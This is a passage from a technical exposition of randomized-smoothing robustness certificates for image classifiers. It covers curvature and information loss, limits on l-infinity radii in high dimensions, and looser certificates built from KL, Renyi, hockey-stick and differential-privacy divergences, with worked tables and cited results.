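In the ball, the boundary bends around the input, but it can also bend away from it. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and B fills a wedge with its tip at x and an opening angle of 36 degrees. The wedge covers a tenth of all directions, so again p_A = 0.9. The boundary of f now passes through x, so an arbitrarily small step can change the answer of f. The smoothed classifier still returns A for every perturbation up to about 2.2σ, which is 1.7 times the certified radius. If B were instead a half-space with p_A still at 0.9, its boundary would be farther from x, at 1.28σ, but the true radius would be smaller, also 1.28σ.

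Bending either way helps because the flat boundary is the worst case. Ettedgui and colleagues call existing certificates "blind to the local curvature" of the decision boundary, and their Theorem 1 measures the effect for cones. (The curvature here belongs to the boundary of f, which can have a sharp corner. The smoothed score can't, since *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* proves a curvature-like limit that holds for every Gaussian-smoothed classifier.)

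The theorem uses uniform noise, so a noisy copy of x is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius r around x. B fills a cone with its tip at x, and θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its side. The attacker may move x by a distance ε of at most r. The most damaging move is straight along the axis into the cone. The proof compares such a move with one that also goes sideways. The sideways movement brings one region of the cone into the noise ball and takes another out. A mirror image of the first region fits inside the second, so moving sideways never helps the attacker.

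Moving x moves the noise ball with it. The old and new balls overlap in the middle, and a crescent is left over on each side:

- The lost crescent lies in the old ball only. Its likelihood ratio is 0.
- The overlap lies in both balls. Its likelihood ratio is 1.
- The gained crescent lies in the new ball only. Its likelihood ratio is infinite, and the measurement at x contains no information about it.

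The worst classifier assigns A to points in increasing order of ratio. It therefore returns A throughout the lost crescent, where votes for A disappear after the move, and B throughout the gained crescent. The certificate is p_A minus the lost crescent's fraction of the ball's volume, or zero if that is negative.

The first half of this assumption is correct for the actual classifier as long as θ is no larger than arccos(ε/2r), because the cone then doesn't touch the lost crescent and every vote there was for A. The pessimism comes from the gained crescent, where the classifier outputs B only inside the cone but the certificate counts the whole crescent as B. The underestimation is the volume of the part of the gained crescent outside the cone, divided by the volume of the ball.

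As the cone narrows, more of the gained crescent lies outside it, so the underestimation rises. In the limit θ = 0 the cone is a line with no volume, the whole crescent belongs to A, and the underestimation is

ν = 1 − I_{1−(ε/2r)²}((d + 1)/2, 1/2).

I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which here gives the fraction of each ball that lies in the overlap. ν is the probability that a random point in the ball lies within ε/2 of the ball's centre, measured along the direction of attack. When the perturbation is half as long as the noise radius (ε = r/2), the formula gives these values.

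| d | Underestimation at θ = 0, for ε = r/2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

At the other end of the range, θ = arccos(ε/2r), the side of the cone passes through the rim where the surfaces of the two balls meet. B then fills the gained crescent, and the underestimation is zero. For ε = r/2 this happens at 75.5 degrees, when the boundary is still a cone and not a plane. Gaussian noise would leave a gap here, because it has only one worst classifier for each perturbation. With uniform noise, errors inside the overlap count the same before and after the move, so their arrangement doesn't matter and many classifiers tie for the worst. Ettedgui and colleagues prove the same result for wedges with two flat faces.

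### What the limit in high dimensions means

For any fixed ε and r, the underestimation at θ = 0 tends to 1, the largest possible value, as d grows. For large d, the certificate therefore guarantees A almost none of the vote, even though the classifier returns A on every noisy copy and would still do so after any perturbation. The size of this gap is partly due to the set-up.

Part of the information loss comes from the noise having bounded support. Uniform noise around the original input never samples the crescent gained when the input shifts, so the classifier could still return B there even if p_A = 1. Gaussian noise has unbounded support, so when p_A is exactly 1 the certified radius is infinite and a constant classifier has no information loss.

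The other contribution comes from holding r fixed. Each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation r/√(d + 2), which shrinks as d grows, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes much larger by comparison. If we instead increase r to keep this standard deviation at s, the underestimation at θ = 0 tends to 2Φ(ε/(2s)) − 1 as d grows, which is 0.38 for ε = s.

Cones that aren't extremely narrow behave in much the same way at fixed r. Ettedgui and colleagues estimated the underestimation by simulation, with 200,000 random points for each angle and dimension, and found that in high dimensions it is large for almost every θ. This is because a cone of fixed angle fills a smaller share of the ball as the dimension grows. At θ = 60 degrees, it fills a quarter of the ball in three dimensions but only about one part in 20 million in 100 dimensions, so nearly all of the gained crescent lies outside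 it. Ettedgui and colleagues also prove that measurements under several noise distributions can bring a certificate as close as desired to the perfect one.

These calculations show that the information loss can be infinite even when f is right at x. They can't be used to estimate the loss for a trained network, because that depends on where the network's errors lie within the noise, and we chose the errors here ourselves. Ettedgui and colleagues found signs of underestimation at nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images they probed, though their count doesn't measure its size. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier and changed its answer within twice the certified radius for about half of the certified images they tried. For those images, the true radius is less than twice the certified one, which puts them much closer to the slab than to the interval or the high-dimensional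 ball.

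## Theorems on high dimension: is the limit in the certificate or in smoothing itself?

Under Gaussian noise, a small image and a large one with the same σ and p_A get the same ℓ2 radius. But many attacks change every pixel slightly, and the same ℓ2 radius protects less against them as the number of coordinates, d, grows. Theorems from 2020 and 2021 show that other kinds of noise do not remove this problem. Some researchers conclude that smoothing itself fails in high dimensions, while others conclude that only the certificates fail.

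### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

If an attacker changes each of the d pixels by at most a, the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most da², so its length is at most a√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

For Gaussian noise, p_A alone can't certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√d. A perturbation that changes every pixel by slightly more than R/√d has an ℓ2 length slightly above R, and the optimality theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that some base classifier with the same p_A has a smoothed prediction that changes under that perturbation. For other ℓp distances with p ≥ 2, where the length is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), the largest radius that p_A alone can certify is R/d^(1/2−1/p).

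The table uses pixel values between 0 and 1, and R = 0.64 is again the radius for σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ radius from R = 0.64, in brightness levels out of 255 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| σ needed for 8 levels if p_A = 0.9 | 1.36 | 9.5 |

An image stored with whole brightness levels can't change by less than one level, so the ImageNet ℓ∞ certificate covers no altered image. A higher p_A helps only a little. Even if f returned the winning class on all 100,000 noisy copies, the confidence bound would limit R to about 3.8σ, and certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels would still require σ of at least 3.2. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

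The conversion works better for small images and small changes. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) used it with σ = 0.12 to certify 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes of up to 2 levels, a higher percentage than any of the six earlier results it listed. An image needed a p_A of at least 0.99985 to be certified. The ImageNet network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 1 had a certified accuracy of 12% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which also converts to about 2 levels. The two networks were trained differently, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of 10, so dimension explains only part of the difference.

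### Why other noise does not help

A short argument covers every noise distribution that has a density and is symmetric about zero. Let s be the root-mean-square size of the noise per pixel. Give each pixel a sign, +1 or −1, multiply each pixel's noise by its sign, and let u be the sum of the results divided by √d.

1. Average u² over the noise and over all possible choices of signs. The products of different pixels cancel, leaving s². At least one choice of signs therefore gives u a mean square of at most s². Keep those signs.
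2. Let f return A when u is at most c, with c chosen so that p_A = 0.9. By symmetry, u lies outside the range from −c to c with probability 0.2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable with a given mean square can be far from zero, then gives c ≤ s/√0.2 ≈ 2.24s.
3. Change every pixel by c/√d in the direction of its sign. This raises u by c, so f now returns A only when the noise's own contribution to u is at most zero. That happens half the time, and A loses its majority.

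A certificate based only on p_A = 0.9 therefore cannot give an ℓ∞ radius above 2.24s/√d. Certifying a radius of 8 brightness levels (8/255) on ImageNet would require s to be at least 5.4, more than five times the full brightness range.

Blum and colleagues prove a related bound without assuming symmetry. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2−1/p) for a large class of distributions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* extends this rate to all distributions under an added condition on accuracy. *Completing the Picture*, by Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), studies ℓ2 radii. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, by Hayes (2020), studies a particular way of computing certificates.

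| Work | Noise covered | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | any distribution | noise needed for a guarantee that holds for every base classifier |
| *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* | symmetric, with independent and identically distributed pixels; some others | largest radius valid for every base classifier with the same p_A and p_B |
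| *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* | any distribution, even a different one at each input | largest radius valid for every two-class base classifier with the same p_A, if smoothing also keeps distant inputs distinguishable |
| Wu and colleagues | continuous and symmetric about zero for ℓ2; spherically symmetric for p > 2 | largest certified radius |
| Hayes | generalized Gaussian, with density falling as exp(−\|z/σ\|^s) in each pixel | radius given by one relaxed certificate |

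Blum and colleagues start from the requirement that a guarantee hold for every base classifier, including the best possible detector of the perturbation. The noise distribution must then look almost the same after any allowed shift. In one dimension, this means that no interval as long as the shift can contain much of the probability, so the noise must spread over many such intervals. They apply this to at least d/2 perpendicular directions, each of which changes many pixels by the same amount, and add up the required spread with the Pythagorean theorem. If γ is the required gap between p_A and p_B, the mean square of the noise per pixel must be at least

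a²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²)

for an ℓ∞ radius of a. The standard deviation therefore has to grow as √d. The constant is weak, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise it. For 8 levels on ImageNet and a gap of 0.8, the formula requires only 0.24 per pixel, and the ImageNet network of Cohen and colleagues was still 67% accurate at σ = 0.25. The theorem establishes how fast the noise must grow, but by itself it does not show that ImageNet is already out of reach.

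Wu and colleagues obtain upper bounds on the ℓ2 radius with a factor of order 1/√d. The Gaussian radius does not shrink with dimension, so these bounds can't mean that all ℓ2 radii do. The argument with signs shows how such a factor can arise. Applied to a perturbation of only the least noisy pixel, it limits the ℓ2 radius at p_A = 0.9 to 2.24L/√d, where L is the root-mean-square length of the whole noise vector. If the noise per pixel is fixed, L grows as √d, so this limit does not depend on d.

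Hayes's result differs in using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to compute a radius that is safe but not necessarily the largest. For p = 4, this divergence includes a term in the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation, which can be √d times its squared ℓ4 length. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified ℓ4 radius is 0.067 times the noise's scale parameter for CIFAR-10 and 0.025 times for ImageNet. Because this certificate has relaxation loss, the drop in its radius doesn't prove that a better certificate's radius would also shrink as the dimension grows.

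### The case that smoothing itself is the problem

Blum and colleagues argue that pixel values stay within a fixed range while the required noise grows without limit, so the noise eventually obscures the image and the smoothed classifier becomes trivial. If so, extra measurements of f can't restore the lost accuracy.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* objects that a bound on the size of the noise is only indirect evidence, and builds accuracy into its own theorem. It asks for two properties:

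- Robustness: if any base classifier gives a class at least a set margin above half the vote at x, that class keeps at least half the vote everywhere within the certified radius.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by a set amount between them.

When the robustness margin is small enough compared with the accuracy difference, the radius is at most a constant times 1/d^(1/2−1/p) for p > 2. For p ≤ 2, it can't grow with d. The proof treats smoothing as a map that sends each input to a noise distribution. Robustness requires nearby inputs to have similar distributions, and accuracy requires distant inputs to have different ones. A property of the distance called its cotype limits how well any map can meet both requirements, and for ℓ∞ this limit gets stricter as d grows. Gaussian noise attains the best possible rate, up to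 a constant.

The paper calls the accuracy condition very mild, since a different base classifier may separate each pair of inputs. But for ℓ∞ the condition is stricter than image classification requires. Two images are one unit apart in ℓ∞ if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other, and the condition requires smoothing to preserve that difference. With Gaussian noise at σ = 9.5, no base classifier's vote share can differ by more than about 4 percentage points between them. The same noise erases broad patterns much less. Two ImageNet-sized images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel are 38.8 apart in ℓ2, and a suitable base classifier's vote share differs by 96 points between them.

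Resolution matters for the same reason. If an image is enlarged by turning each pixel into a k by k block of identical pixels, √d grows by a factor of k. A classifier that averages each block reduces the noise by the same factor, so σ can grow in proportion to √d without losing accuracy, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Blum and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 48 and 64 while raising σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The three curves of certified accuracy were similar, which they took as support for their prediction that the radius is proportional to σ/√d. The result also indicates that noise growing as √d doesn't have to ruin a classifier when the extra pixels carry no new information.

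Real photographs contain fine detail that helps to tell classes apart, so they can't tolerate as much extra noise as enlarged thumbnails. How much they can tolerate has to be measured. The loss of accuracy at σ = 1 is better evidence than any of these theorems that 8 levels is out of reach on ImageNet, though it comes from one network design and one training method.

### The case that the certificate is the problem

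Ettedgui and colleagues argue that these limits are "not intrinsic" to smoothing and come from certifying with too little information. In the theorems, the worst base classifier can depend on the noise distribution. In the argument with signs, that classifier only adds up all the pixels, each with a fixed plus or minus sign, and a trained network need not resemble it.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* limits its conclusion in the same way. The barrier applies to methods that use only the probability of correct classification under noise, and the paper suggests using more information about f to get around it. It also leaves open whether a similar barrier exists for more than two classes. Existing certificates would not benefit if there were none, because they consider only the top two classes and bound each separately.

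Ettedgui and colleagues also separate the noise that defines g from the noise used to study f. Extra measurements at certification time leave g unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. They do add computation, and the number of noise distributions their method needs to approach the perfect certificate generally grows exponentially with d.

Linear classifiers show how much the true ℓ∞ radius can depend on f. Suppose f has weights w and its boundary is an ℓ2 distance D from x. Its certified and true ℓ2 radii are then both D, and its true ℓ∞ radius is D‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With D = 0.64 and ImageNet's dimension, the ℓ∞ radius depends heavily on how the weights are spread.

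| Weights | True ℓ∞ radius | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| all on one pixel | D | 163 |
| drawn at random from a Gaussian | about 1.25D/√d | 0.53 |
| the same size on every pixel | D/√d | 0.42 |

The certificate gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.42 levels in all three cases. If only one pixel matters, the true radius is 388 times as large, and knowing the weights would recover the whole difference. With random weights, the true radius is only 25% larger, because the classifier really is that fragile. So even when an ℓ2 certificate is exact, the ℓ∞ certificate derived from it can miss anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the true radius.

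### A limit that applies to every certificate

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also argues for using more information, but Theorem 6 in its appendix, which concerns the ball classifier described earlier, gives a case where information can't help. The theorem covers smoothing distributions with density proportional to

‖z‖^(−2k) exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ′²)),

where k does not depend on d and σ′ keeps the average squared length at dσ². Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian. If the ball contains a fixed share, below 100%, of Gaussian noise, then for any constant c > 0 no method can certify an ℓ2 radius of c√d once d is large enough.

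The proof constructs a successful attack. A perturbation of length c√d adds about c²d to the squared length of most noise vectors, while the ball's margin grows only as √d, so most noisy copies fall outside the ball and the correct class gets at most 49% of the vote. Any certificate that covered this perturbation would be false, even if it used complete knowledge of f.

A constant ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of order √d. The true ℓ2 radius of the ball grows only as d^(1/4), so the true ℓ∞ radius of this smoothed classifier tends to zero. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the true ℓ∞ radius is about 23 pixel levels at CIFAR-10's dimension and 8.7 at ImageNet's, while the certificate gives 2.9 and 0.42. Better information could close most of this gap at either dimension, but the radius would still shrink as d grows.

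The main text of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* describes Theorem 6 as ruling out radii of order √d for any certification method, without repeating the condition on f. The theorem needs that condition because the interval classifier, which returns the wrong class only between σ and 1.57σ along one axis, has an infinite true radius under Gaussian noise in every dimension. Some classifiers with p_A = 0.9 can therefore have a radius of order √d under Gaussian smoothing. The theorem also doesn't apply to all noise. When k is close to d/2, the lengths of the noise vectors vary widely, and the same paper proves a radius of order √d for classifiers that include the ball. Only part of that gain comes from measuring f more thoroughly. The rest comes from changing the smoothing distribution, which changes g and its true radius.

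### What more information could recover

The upper bounds on radii certified from p_A and p_B limit what one can prove when the base classifier f is otherwise unknown. More information about f can raise a certificate above these bounds, up to the true radius of g. More information can't increase the true radius, which is small in ℓ∞ for linear classifiers with weights spread over many pixels and shrinks as d grows for the ball under Gaussian noise. It also can't restore accuracy that f loses when the noise hides details it needs.

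The theorems don't show which of these limits a trained network reaches first. Wu and colleagues report that on real data the certified radius is close to their upper bounds, but those bounds limit the radius that can be certified, not the true radius. Cohen and colleagues found attacks that succeeded within twice the certified radius, but they measured distance in ℓ2, so these attacks don't settle the ℓ∞ question. An attack of a given ℓ2 length that changes only a few pixels can have an ℓ∞ length far above R/√d. Attacks that change every pixel by only slightly more than R/√d would test the ℓ∞ certificate directly. If they succeeded, more information about f could enlarge the certificate only slightly.

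## Looser bounds from divergences between noise distributions

The Neyman-Pearson certificate uses the full noise distribution at the perturbed input. The first certificates for smoothing instead used a divergence, a single number that measures how much the noise distribution at x + δ differs from the one at x.

1. Compute the divergence D between the noise at x + δ and the noise at x.
2. Take the set of all distributions, Gaussian or not, whose divergence from the noise at x is at most D.
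3. Find the smallest share of the vote that class A could have under any distribution in this set, given p_A.

The certificate is sound because the set includes the actual noise distribution at x + δ, so A's actual share is at least this minimum. But no perturbation could produce most of the other distributions in the set. Including them can only lower the minimum, and the certified radius shrinks with it. This shortfall is relaxation loss, and it would remain even if f were the worst classifier in the consistent set.

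### Four divergences

Let X be a noisy copy of x, let Y be a noisy copy of x + δ, and let r(z) = μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) be the likelihood ratio. All logarithms here are natural.

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Y relative to X is E[r(X) log r(X)], which equals the average of log r over noisy copies of x + δ.
- The Rényi divergence of order α is log E[r(X)^α] / (α − 1). As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence.
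- The hockey-stick divergence with threshold t is E[max(r(X) − t, 0)]. Its name comes from the graph of max(r − t, 0), which is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line.
- The total variation distance is the hockey-stick divergence with t = 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The KL and hockey-stick divergences both have the form E[F(r(X))] for a convex function F. Divergences of this form are called f-divergences, where f refers to the convex function, not the base classifier. The Rényi divergence is an increasing function of an f-divergence.

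Swapping X and Y generally changes the KL divergence, but for Gaussian noise it is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) in both directions. The Rényi divergence of order α for Gaussian noise is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

### Why the votes cannot move further than the noise

Let q be A's share of the vote at x + δ. Look only at the region where f returns A. It has probability p_A at x and q at x + δ, so the average of r over the noisy copies of x that land there is q/p_A. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average of F(r) over the region is therefore at least F(q/p_A). The same argument applies to the region where f returns something else, and adding the two parts gives

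E[F(r(X))] ≥ p_A F(q/p_A) + (1 − p_A) F((1 − q)/(1 − p_A)).

The left side is the divergence between the two noise distributions, and the right side is the divergence between the two vote distributions, with all classes other than A counted together. The inequality holds by the data-processing inequality, since applying the same function, here f, to two random variables can't increase the divergence between their distributions.

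In the earlier example with four possible noisy inputs, p_A is 0.7 and the exact worst-case share is 0.3. The KL divergence between the two noise distributions is 0.456 in both directions. With the original noise relative to the perturbed noise, the inequality becomes

0.7 log(0.7/q) + 0.3 log(0.3/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.456,

which gives q ≥ 0.246. The other direction gives q ≥ 0.237. Both are valid and both are below 0.3.

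The distribution that attains 0.246 shows what the relaxation lets in.

| Outcome | Probability at x | Actual probability at x + δ | Worst distribution with the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The worst distribution multiplies the first two probabilities by the same factor, 0.35, and the last two by 2.5. Part of the actual perturbation's divergence comes from differences within each pair, which don't affect the vote. For a strictly convex F, such as the one for KL divergence, Jensen's inequality holds with equality only if the likelihood ratio is constant on A's region and constant outside it. With Gaussian noise the ratio varies from point to point, so the bound is always somewhat loose.

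The hockey-stick function is different because it is straight on each side of t. Jensen's inequality is then exact whenever the ratio is at most t throughout A's region and at least t everywhere else, and the worst classifier in the Neyman-Pearson lemma has exactly this form. A hockey-stick divergence with the right threshold therefore loses nothing. The bound it gives is

q ≥ 1 − t(1 − p_A) − H_t,

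where H_t is the divergence. In the four-outcome example H₁ is 0.4, so q is at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, the exact answer. In general the best threshold depends on p_A and δ, and one has to maximise over t.

### Radii for Gaussian noise

To turn a divergence into a radius for two classes, find how far the vote would have to move to become an even split, then find the perturbation length at which the noise has moved that far. With p_A = 0.9, the KL divergence of an even split relative to the original vote is

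½ log(0.5/0.9) + ½ log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511.

Setting ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) equal to 0.511 gives a radius of 1.01σ. Taking the divergence in the other direction gives 0.368, and the radius falls to 0.86σ. This second direction gave the better bound in the four-outcome example, so neither direction is always better.

Li and colleagues use the Rényi divergence and choose the best order. Their proof asks which vote distribution with a different winner is closest to the original one. It turns out that the top two classes tie in that distribution, while the others keep their proportions to each other. The resulting radius is the largest value, over all α > 1, of

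σ √(−(2/α) log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)), with M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

(This is the original version because the restatement in an appendix by Cohen and colleagues misplaces the outer exponent.) For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best order is about α = 1.47, which gives a radius of 1.03σ. At α = 5, the radius would be only 0.76σ.

The table gives radii in units of σ for two classes. Its last row is the differential-privacy bound of Lecuyer and colleagues.

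| Bound | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson (exact) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| KL, perturbed relative to original | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 |
| KL, original relative to perturbed | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| Differential privacy | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The best Rényi order gives a radius about a fifth smaller than the exact one in all three columns. Total variation is almost exact at p_A = 0.6, where the best hockey-stick threshold is 1.03, close to the value of 1 that total variation uses. The exact radius has no upper limit, but even when p_A is 1, total variation can certify at most 1.35σ, and the KL divergence of the original noise relative to the perturbed noise at most 1.18σ.

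The slab classifier described earlier, which has p_A = 0.9, has a true radius of 1.64σ, but the Rényi certificate gives 1.03σ. Information loss accounts for 0.36σ of the 0.61σ gap, and relaxation loss accounts for the other 0.25σ. For a linear classifier with the same p_A, the gap is 0.25σ, all of it from relaxation loss.

### What the looser bounds are good for

With Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, there is no reason to accept a looser bound, because the exact formula is just as easy to compute. Li and colleagues concede that Cohen and colleagues' bound is tighter in this case, but argue that its analysis is hard to extend to other distances because it relies on the noise being the same in every direction.

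When the noise is independent across pixels, the KL and Rényi divergences are easy to compute because they add up over pixels. For example, if pixel i has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_i, the KL divergence is the sum of δ_i²/(2σ_i²). An exact bound requires the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio, which is a product of one random factor per pixel. That product has a simple distribution for Gaussian noise, but not for most other noise. The hockey-stick divergences, which can give the exact bound, don't add up over pixels, so they are also harder to compute. The bounds from the easier divergences can be much looser in high dimensions, as in the KL-based certificate behind Hayes's result on dimension.

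An additive divergence can also give an exact bound. For Laplace noise with scale λ, Li and colleagues let the Rényi order go to infinity, so the divergence becomes ‖δ‖₁/λ, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified ℓ1 radius is −λ log(1 − 0.9 + 0.1) = 1.61λ. Suppose the perturbation changes one pixel and f returns B when the noise on that pixel is above 1.61λ. This region has probability 0.1 at x. A shift of 1.61λ multiplies the Laplace density by 5 everywhere in the region, so its probability becomes 0.5. The likelihood ratio is at its maximum throughout B's region, so the bound on the growth of B's probability is exact.

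### The differential-privacy bound

In differential privacy, a randomised computation is (β, γ)-private if changing one record in the database can't raise the probability of any outcome above e^β times its original value plus γ. (The usual symbols are ε and δ, which have other meanings here.) Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and the pixels as its records. Adding noise to the image makes the classification private in this sense, with perturbations of limited length replacing changes to one record.

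Their certificate combines two consequences of the definition:

- A's share at x is at most e^β times its share at x + δ, plus γ.
- The rival's share at x + δ is at most e^β times its share at x, plus γ.

The first puts a floor under A's share at x + δ and the second puts a ceiling on the rival's. The floor is above the ceiling if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β) γ.

What remains is to find β and γ for a given amount of noise. Lecuyer and colleagues took a standard formula from the privacy literature, which holds for β up to 1:

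γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²)).

Cohen and colleagues substitute this into the condition, solve for ‖δ‖, and take the largest radius over all allowed β. At p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best β is about 0.94 and the radius is 0.39σ, less than a third of the exact value.

Most of this loss comes from the formula for γ. The smallest γ that makes the definition true is the hockey-stick divergence with threshold e^β. For Gaussian noise it is

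Φ(s/2 − β/s) − e^β Φ(−s/2 − β/s), where s = ‖δ‖/σ.

At β = 0.94 and s = 0.39, the exact γ is 0.0016, while the standard formula gives 0.069, about 40 times as much. Using the exact γ in the same condition and re-optimizing β raises the radius to 1.05σ. The best β is then zero, where the condition is the same as the total variation bound. The radius is still below 1.28σ because the condition uses a single, non-negative β for both classes.

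Unlike the basic Gaussian formula, the differential-privacy argument lets Lecuyer and colleagues add noise after the first layers of a network instead of to the image. They limit how much those layers can magnify a perturbation and scale the noise accordingly. The layers after the noise can do anything, as long as they don't use the original image again, because any further processing of a private result keeps it private, which is another form of the data-processing inequality.

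### A convex problem in two variables

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, generalized the method to any smoothing distribution and any f-divergence. *CRFL* (2021), which applies the method to attacks on training data, gives a full derivation for the KL divergence.

For a given rival class B, let m(z) be +1 where f returns A, −1 where it returns B and 0 elsewhere. A beats B at x + δ if the average of m over the noise there is positive. Any distribution over noisy inputs that has a density relative to the noise at x can be written through its likelihood ratio r, so the worst case is the solution of

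minimise E[r(X) m(X)] over functions r ≥ 0, with E[r(X)] = 1 and E[F(r(X))] ≤ D.

In the Neyman-Pearson problem the noise is fixed and the classifier varies. Here the classifier is fixed for the moment and the noise varies. The problem looks hard, since r has a separate value at every possible noisy image. Lagrangian duality reduces it to two numbers. Give the divergence constraint a price λ ≥ 0 and the total-probability constraint a price κ, and add both to the objective. The best r at each point no longer depends on its values elsewhere, so we can solve for it point by point. The result is the lower bound

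κ − λD − E[F*_λ(κ − m(X))], where F*_λ(u) is the maximum over v ≥ 0 of uv − λF(v).

Every choice of λ and κ gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact minimum. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the prediction holds. The search has two variables, however many pixels the image has. Stopping the optimiser early may make the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the radius is still correct.

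In the setting that Dvijotham and colleagues call "information-limited", only p_A and p_B are known. That is enough to compute the expectation, because m takes only three values:

E[F*_λ(κ − m(X))] = p_A F*_λ(κ − 1) + p_B F*_λ(κ + 1) + (1 − p_A − p_B) F*_λ(κ).

For the KL divergence, *CRFL* solves the two-variable problem by hand. The prediction holds for every distribution with

D ≤ −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

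When the top class has a share of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1, the right side is 0.511, as before. If the runner-up has only 0.04, the right side rises to 0.822 and the Gaussian radius to 1.28σ, while the exact formula gives 1.52σ.

One can also impose several divergence constraints at once, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. If the constraints cover the hockey-stick divergences at all thresholds, one of them reproduces the Neyman-Pearson bound, so the relaxation loses nothing. With fewer constraints, the loss depends on how close the available thresholds are to the best one.

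*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* reported in 2020 that its method improved on earlier work in "computation time or certified robustness" on several image classification tasks and one audio task. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations, any improvement has to be in speed, because no information-limited certificate can be larger than the standard radius. Larger radii require either another kind of noise or perturbation, for which the earlier bounds were loose, or more information about the classifier.

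*CRFL* considers an attacker who corrupts part of the training data in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It adds noise to the model's parameters instead of the input. Because many rounds of noisy training follow the attack, an exact distribution for the final model would be very hard to write down. Its KL divergence is easier to bound, since each later round is a form of data processing and can only shrink the divergence. The analysis multiplies the divergence by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 in each round, where ρ is a limit on the size of the parameters and σ is the training noise. If the two are equal, the factor is 0.68, and ten rounds shrink the divergence to about 2% of its initial value. More recently, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) used the same dual problem for noise on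 both a network's weights and its input.

### When a relaxation beats the Neyman-Pearson certificate

Dvijotham and colleagues also consider a "full-information" setting, in which the certificate uses the function m itself rather than just p_A and p_B. For an ordinary vote, this does not tighten the bound, because p_A and p_B already determine the expectation in it. It helps when the network outputs scores that can take many values.

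Suppose there are two classes and the smoothed classifier averages class A's score, which is between 0 and 1, instead of counting votes. It returns A if the average is above one half. On noisy copies of x, let the score be 1 with probability 5/6 and 0.4 with probability 1/6, so the average is 0.9. The radii below are for Gaussian noise.

| | Average score known | Distribution of scores at x known |
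|---|---|---|
| KL, perturbed relative to original | 1.01σ | 1.46σ |
| Exact noise distribution | 1.28σ | 1.93σ |

If we know only the average, we have to allow for scores of 1 on 90% of noisy copies and 0 on the rest. If we know the distribution, we know that the low score is 0.4, so the average falls to one half only when the share of noisy copies with the high score drops from 5/6 to 1/6. That takes a KL divergence of 1.07, which corresponds to 1.46σ. The KL bound computed from the distribution is therefore larger than the Neyman-Pearson bound computed from the average alone.

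This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which concerns certificates that use only the average. The KL bound treats the noise less exactly but rules out more classifiers, and in this example ruling out more classifiers gains more than the inexactness loses. The bottom right entry shows that the relaxation still loses 0.47σ compared with an exact bound that uses the same information.

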